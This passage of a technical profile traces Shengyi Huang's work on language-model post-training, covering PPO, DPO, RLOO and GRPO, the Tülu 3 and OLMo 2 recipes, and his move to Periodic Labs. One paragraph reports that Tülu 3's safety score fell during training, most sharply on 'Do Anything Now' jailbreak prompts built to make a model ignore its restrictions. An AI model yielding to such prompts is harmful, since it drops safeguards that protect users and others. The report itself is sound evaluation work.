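By then many open projects had given up on PPO because it required so much memory and computation. It keeps four models in memory: the policy, the value model, the reward model and a frozen copy of the SFT model for the KL penalty. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that a 7B model needs about 280 GB for all four, including the extra data stored for each weight during training, compared with 126 GB for SFT. The policy must also generate new answers throughout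 training, one token at a time.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids most of this by training the policy directly on the human comparisons. Its loss is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by $\beta\,d(x,y)$, where $d$ is the log-probability difference from the KL penalty. An answer scores well if the policy assigns it a higher probability than the SFT model did. Minimising the loss raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, without a reward model, a value model or newly generated answers. By the survey's counting method, the policy and the frozen copy together need about 140 GB, half as much as PPO.

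DPO learns only from answers already in the dataset. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies this as its main limitation, because the policy can't generate new answers and get feedback on them. Huang and colleagues found another weakness when they trained DPO on the same comparisons, in the same order, as their reward models. DPO's built-in score matched the human choice less often than the separate reward model did, across all three model sizes and all four random seeds. They suspect one cause is that a reward model can change a score substantially through its last layer, whereas DPO must shift the probabilities of many tokens to do the same.

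The difference also appears in the summaries. *REBEL* (2024), which proposes another alternative to PPO, reports these win rates against human-written summaries in the same task.

| Model size | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 24.9% | 42.7% | 51.7% |
| 2.8B | 28.2% | 53.7% | 67.4% |
| 6.9B | 45.2% | 68.4% | 77.6% |

GPT-4 judged every result except the 77.6%, which comes from Huang and colleagues, who used GPT-3.5. This makes the last row less reliable. At the two smaller sizes, PPO leads by 9 and 14 points, far more than the spread between seeds, though someone with a single GPU might still reasonably choose DPO.

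### RLOO

In June 2024, TRL added REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which still trains on newly generated answers but drops the value model. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) introduced the addition. REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient method, and its leave-one-out version dates to 2019. Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) had just applied that version to language models in *Back to Basics*, arguing that RLHF doesn't need many of PPO's components.

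RLOO samples $k$ answers to each prompt and judges each one against the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Suppose four answers to one prompt score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and each answer's baseline is the average score of the other three. The last answer has a baseline of 2, so its advantage is 4. The third has a baseline of 3 and an advantage of 0, and the first two have advantages of about −2.67 and −1.33. The update makes the last answer more likely and the first two less likely. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that leaving an answer out of its own baseline keeps the estimate unbiased, because the baseline then doesn't depend on that answer.

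PPO uses a value model to estimate an advantage for each token. RLOO treats the whole answer as one action, so every token gets the same advantage. TRL's version of RLOO still uses the PPO loss, which reduces to REINFORCE when the probability ratio is 1. The announcement cites Huang's earlier paper on A2C for this reduction.

Hugging Face found that RLOO used 50 to 70% less memory than PPO. According to the survey, removing the value model alone saves 45%, because it is one of the two models being trained. RLOO was also twice as fast as PPO at 1B parameters and up to three times as fast at 6.9B. These gains depend on $k$, the number of answers per prompt, because each extra answer takes time to generate. *REBEL* describes RLOO with four answers per prompt as slow and says it uses a lot of memory.

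A 6.9B model trained with RLOO from the N+ project's SFT and reward models, using two answers per prompt, won 78.7% of comparisons with human summaries, about the same as PPO. GPT-4 was the judge. At 1B, RLOO won 40.1% and the SFT model 21.3%. TRL's PPO documentation lists 64.7% for PPO at 1B, but this can't be compared directly with RLOO's 40.1% to determine which method is better, because the judge was GPT-4o mini, under which the 1B SFT model also scored higher, at 33.0%.

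RLOO also had a numerical problem. To save memory, the models' numbers were stored in bf16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Token probabilities computed while generating an answer therefore differed slightly from those computed during training, so their ratio wasn't exactly 1. PPO clips each token separately and lost about 3% of its data this way, while RLOO multiplies the errors across the whole answer and lost 20 to 40%.

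The announcement illustrates this with a short answer whose ratio was 12.2, but that figure uses ten tokens on one side of the ratio and nine on the other. With the same nine tokens on both sides, the ratio from the printed numbers is about 0.98. The explanation is still plausible. Random errors of 5% per token, as in the example, would add up to nearly 30% over a 30-token summary, which is above the 20% at which clipping begins.

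### TRL in 2026

Hugging Face released version 1.0 of TRL in March 2026. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports more than 75 training methods and 3 million downloads a month. TRL's developers promise not to break the stable part of the library, which includes SFT, DPO, reward modelling, RLOO and GRPO, a close relative of RLOO. The trainer list in Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation marks PPO as experimental, so the method that Huang put the most effort into reproducing is no longer in the stable part.

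Later evidence has been more favorable to RLOO. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) reports a small test in which models trained to locate items on a computer screen averaged 65.7% with RLOO and 65.3% with GRPO.

TRL's developers also now prefer separate, explicit programs to shared classes, even though this means duplicating code. Much of the RLOO code matches the GRPO code almost line for line. The developers compare this policy to that of Transformers, Hugging Face's main model library, but CleanRL had also followed it.

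### Team projects

Huang also worked on larger projects at Hugging Face. He co-authored *Zephyr* (2023) with 13 others, which used DPO to train a 7B chat model on preferences supplied by another AI model instead of people. "Constitutional AI with Open LLMs" (2024), of which he was first author, tested an Anthropic method on open models. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and DPO then trains it to prefer the revised answers to the originals. He also co-authored NuminaMath (2024), a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. A 7B model trained on it won the first progress prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, solving 29 of 50 unseen problems.

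## Training open models at Ai2 and the move to Periodic Labs

Huang was working at Ai2 by November 2024 and left between May and July 2025. While there, he helped train Tülu 3, a family of chat models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and OLMo 2, Ai2's own family of language models. Ai2 released both families with their training data and code.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) names Huang as a core contributor and credits him with work on supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, reinforcement learning and evaluation. It lists the contributors to each area alphabetically, except for reinforcement learning, where Huang comes first. In a podcast interview, *The RLVR Revolution* (Latent Space, July 2025), Nathan Lambert, who brought the team together, described Huang as more or less Ai2's lead RL engineer. He said that Huang and Hamish Ivison, a student at the University of Washington, led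 most of the technical work on the project's new RL method. By the time of the interview, Huang had left for a start-up that was still unannounced.

### The Tülu 3 recipe

Lambert recalls in *Farewell Ai2*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that the goal was to beat Meta's post-training of Llama 3 starting from Meta's base model. The team trained versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters in three stages.

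The first stage, SFT, used about 939,000 prompts with example answers. Some prompts came from real conversations. For others, the team used GPT-4o to write mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks from the viewpoints of about 250,000 made-up people, because a model tends to repeat itself without such cues.

For the second stage, DPO, they collected answers from the SFT model and other models and compared them in pairs, producing 354,192 preferences. They used a variant of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability difference by the answer's length, so that an answer isn't favored for its length alone.

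At Hugging Face, Huang had found PPO better than DPO at summarising. In a comparison on Tülu's data, PPO scored about the same as DPO or slightly lower, and it took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. The team hadn't tuned PPO's reward model, so the test is better evidence of how much compute each method needs than of which method is better. They chose DPO for preference training and saved PPO for the last stage.

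### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Including the last stage in a general recipe was new, though others had already used similar methods for mathematics alone. Lambert traces the idea to a conversation with John Schulman, first author of the PPO paper, who told him that "everyone just does RL on outputs". The team first considered the name "RL from ground truths" but settled on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a program can also check responses to tasks with no single true answer, such as writing code or following an instruction.

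RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking program:

$$R(x,y) = v(x,y) - \beta\,d(x,y), \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second term is the KL penalty, now measured from the DPO model.

The training set had 29,946 prompts. About a quarter were school word problems from GSM8K and another quarter were competition problems from MATH. For both, the program extracted the final answer and compared it with the known one. The rest were instructions with a constraint, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and each type of constraint had its own checking function.

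Much of the PPO set-up came from Huang's N+ paper. The team switched off dropout, started the value model from a reward model and penalised answers that never ended by 10 points instead of the paper's 1. In their tests, a value model copied from a general reward model gave better results than one copied from the DPO model. Adding the reward model's score to the verifiable reward made the results noisier.

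The table shows scores before and after RLVR.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 87.2 → 85.5 | 89.0 → 88.3 | 85.5 → 86.7 |

These gains are modest, and part of them may come from selection, since the team picked the final 8B model from many saved versions by its scores on MATH and IFEval. The large gain at 405B was partly a recovery, because that model had scored 63.4 on MATH after SFT and lost 3.5 points during DPO, before RLVR. But its MATH score was still rising when the team stopped the RLVR run after 75 updates for lack of computing power.

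The safety score measures how well a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The 8B model's score fell at each training stage, from 93.1 after SFT to 85.5 at the end. It fell most on "Do Anything Now" prompts, which are designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. That score dropped from 88.3 to 62.0, mostly during DPO.

Tülu 3 beat Meta's chat models at all three sizes on the tests that guided its development. On a second, held-out set, Meta's models led by 36.4 to 34.2 at 8B and by 51.3 to 47.2 at 70B, though nobody outside Meta knows whether its developers had used those tests. The second set included a version of IFEval with new constraints. The 8B Tülu scored 24.3 on it, against 82.4 on the original, and Meta's 8B model fell almost as far. Lambert and colleagues conclude that models which do well on IFEval have probably learned its particular constraints.

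Researchers disagree about how much RLVR can teach a model. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) cites several studies as evidence that RL mainly amplifies behaviour the model already has from pretraining or SFT. In one, RL helped Qwen models a lot and Llama models only a little, perhaps because Qwen already tended to write words like "wait" and "verify" while reasoning. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) also cites the opposite view, from Yuan, Chen and colleagues, that models learn new skills in RL by composing old ones.

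The 405B run fits the first view better. Its MATH score rose by more than five points in the first 25 updates, which is very little training for learning new mathematics. But the run was short and used one narrow dataset, so it can't rule out that a model learns more with longer training.

### Generating answers while training

RL on a language model involves two jobs, writing answers and learning from them. If separate processors do these in turn, one group is always idle. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ran both at once, as Cleanba had done for games. But the learner then always trains on answers from a slightly older policy, which give a worse training signal.

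Online DPO was the most robust to old data of the RLHF algorithms they tried. It samples two answers from the policy, uses a reward model to pick the better one and applies the DPO loss to the pair. Larger models were also more robust than small ones. An 8B chatbot trained about 40% faster than with the alternating method and performed just as well, and a 1B model trained on GSM8K about 70% faster. Attempts to save even more compute lowered performance.

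Tülu 3 used the same arrangement. In the 405B run, 16 GPUs generated answers and 240 trained the model. Generating a batch took about 550 seconds, training took 1,500, and copying the new weights across took 25. These steps would take about 2,075 seconds in sequence, but generating answers during training reduces the total by roughly a quarter, to about 1,525. The learner always used the second-newest batch, a rule from Cleanba that keeps the age of the data constant.

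Overlapping the two jobs has become more valuable as models write longer answers, because one slow answer can hold up a whole batch, a problem that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as common when training reasoning models. Researchers have since tried much older data. Algorithms usually correct for its age by weighting each answer by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and when the policy has changed a lot, a few answers get enormous weights. The effective sample size measures the damage:

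$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four answers with equal weights count as four, but with weights of 9, 1, 1 and 1 they count as only 1.7. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Luke Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a collapse in this effective count predicts when the updates become too noisy. They kept training stable on data up to 128 updates old by tying the learning rate to the count and adding a better baseline. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method designed for old data matched or outperformed GRPO, the standard algorithm for newer data, on competition mathematics and code. Tülu's fixed short delay was cautious compared with these results.

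### Retraining OLMo 2

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), which Huang co-authored, applied the Tülu 3 recipe to OLMo 2. The first post-trained models had a faulty tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It split text by different rules from the one used to train the base models. Ai2 relabelled these models as previews and trained new ones.

Huang (2025) wrote in a series of Bluesky posts on 6 January that the fault had no easy workaround and that a test had shown a drop of about half a point in the average score. The team therefore reran the same recipe with the correct tokenizer. The new 13B model was worse after each stage of training (SFT, DPO and RLVR).

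After they tuned the settings, the second attempt followed instructions much better but was still weak on GSM8K and MATH. To raise the GSM8K score, Huang ran further RLVR on GSM8K's training problems with a stronger KL penalty. This led to two more versions, and he was happy with the last. The replacement 13B model needed three RLVR runs, whereas the first had needed only one, with a smooth learning curve. The 7B model, by contrast, "just works".

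He concluded from this that modern language model training feels "result-reproducible" but not "process-reproducible". A team can usually reach the same score again if it keeps adjusting, but it may not get there by repeating the same steps.

Huang didn't know why the scores had dropped. The tokenizer had changed, so the steps weren't quite identical, and the old settings may have suited the old tokens. The team had presumably also kept those settings because they scored well, in which case some of the original score was luck that a second run wouldn't repeat. Several runs with different seeds would help tell these explanations apart, as they did in Huang's earlier papers, but they take far more compute at 13B than on an Atari game.

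*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) post-trained 1B OLMo 2 models using Ai2's published scripts. It checked its DPO settings against the log of Ai2's own run and found that they matched, apart from differences such as the starting model, file paths and the source of the tokenizer. Both runs took 2,905 steps. This shows that the process is documented well enough for outsiders to follow, but not that it gives the same model each time.

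### GRPO and Tülu 3.1

For the 405B Tülu, the team had used a value model of only 8B parameters to reduce the computing needed. They suggested that future work try an algorithm without a value model, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Huang used GRPO for Tülu 3.1, an 8B model that Ai2 released in February 2025.

GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

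$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in answer $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$, and the update uses PPO's clipped objective. Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct and earn 10 points each. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to 2.65. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Unlike RLOO, GRPO includes each answer in its own baseline and divides by the standard deviation.

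Tülu 3.1 used the same RLVR data as Tülu 3, and Huang called it "considerably better" at MATH and GSM8K. He thought its longer training explained part of the gain. To check, he trained with PPO and GRPO on the MATH problems alone, with almost identical settings. PPO scored close to the original Tülu 3, while GRPO scored higher. This suggests that GRPO contributed to the gain, though he mentioned only one such comparison.

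Researchers have not settled on the best way to normalise the rewards. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the competing advice on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its co-author Shengyi Huang is almost certainly the same person, since he is listed under CleanRL and the corresponding author, Weixun Wang, also worked with him on the 37 PPO details. The paper found that most tricks help only in certain set-ups. For instance, dividing by the standard deviation can do harm when nearly all the answers to a prompt are right or nearly all are wrong, because the divisor is then tiny and the update too large. The paper's own method subtracts the group's mean, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch and gives every token equal weight in the loss. With an ordinary PPO loss and no value model, it beat GRPO on average across six mathematics tests.

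### Estimating the KL divergence

GRPO also adds the KL penalty directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. In January 2025 Huang wanted to know why DeepSeek had combined this with an unusual formula for the KL divergence, which he credits to Schulman. He compared three ways to estimate the divergence from a sampled token, each using the ratio $r$ of the token's probability under the reference model to its probability under the policy.

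| | $k_1 = -\log r$ | $k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2$ | $k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 2$ | −0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| $r = 0.5$ | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| $r = 148$ | −5.0 | 12.5 | 142 |

The first is the log-probability difference from the ordinary KL penalty. It is right on average, but it can be negative for a single token, while a divergence is never negative. The third, which DeepSeek uses, adds $r - 1$ to the first. Since $r$ averages 1 over the policy's tokens, this leaves the average unchanged, and the result is never below zero.

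Huang found $k_3$ much more stable than $k_1$ as part of the loss, and $k_2$ seemed to work too. The gradients explain why. For a token with probability $p$ under the policy, they are

$$\nabla k_1 = \nabla \log p, \qquad \nabla k_2 = -\log r\,\nabla \log p, \qquad \nabla k_3 = (1-r)\,\nabla \log p.$$

Minimising $k_1$ lowers the probability of every sampled token, regardless of its probability under the reference model. Minimising either of the other two raises a token's probability when the reference model's is higher than the policy's ($r > 1$) and lowers it when the reference model's is lower, which pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

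When Huang put $k_3$ into PPO's reward instead, training became unstable. The last row of the table suggests why. If the policy samples a token that is far more likely under the reference model, $k_3$ becomes enormous, and the penalty on that single token can outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

### Later OLMo models

Huang's posts also describe his work on three later releases. In February 2025 the team retrained OLMoE, a model small enough to run on a phone, with the Tülu 3 recipe, and RLVR raised its GSM8K score by almost 10 points. The team used GRPO for the RLVR stage of the 32B OLMo 2, released in March. For the 1B OLMo 2 in May, they ran RLVR first on the mixed data and then on MATH alone.

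The 1B model beat a Qwen model by almost 26 points on IFEval. Huang looked into the gap and found that the 1B model was good at following instructions such as writing without commas. This skill is real, but the training data contained the same kinds of constraints as the test, and Tülu 3's results on new constraints suggest that much of the lead might not carry over to them.

With the later releases, Ai2 also published the intermediate versions from RL training, so other researchers can study how a model changed during training. In these months, Huang posted about training and its results, but not about AI risk or governance.

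### Periodic Labs

Periodic Labs, the start-up Huang had joined, launched publicly on 30 September 2025. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who had led post-training at OpenAI, and Dogus Cubuk, who had led work at Google DeepMind on finding new materials with AI. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz announced that the investment firm had led a $300 million founding round. Periodic Labs lists Huang as a member of its founding team, without a job title, along with Rishabh Agarwal, one of his co-authors on asynchronous RLHF.

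The company is building AI models that propose experiments, and automated laboratories that carry them out. Midha (2025) writes in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that robots will mix and heat powders in search of new superconductors, magnets and heat shields. The models will read the literature, run simulations, predict a material's properties and learn from the measured result. The company was also training AI agents for a semiconductor manufacturer whose chips had trouble shedding heat.

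Periodic Labs describes nature as the RL environment, so its plan is close to RLVR, with a laboratory measurement in place of the checking program. A program can check a mathematics answer almost instantly and at almost no cost, but a furnace experiment takes time and its measurements contain errors. If each reward is this hard to obtain, it matters more how much a model can learn from each result, including results from an older version of the model.
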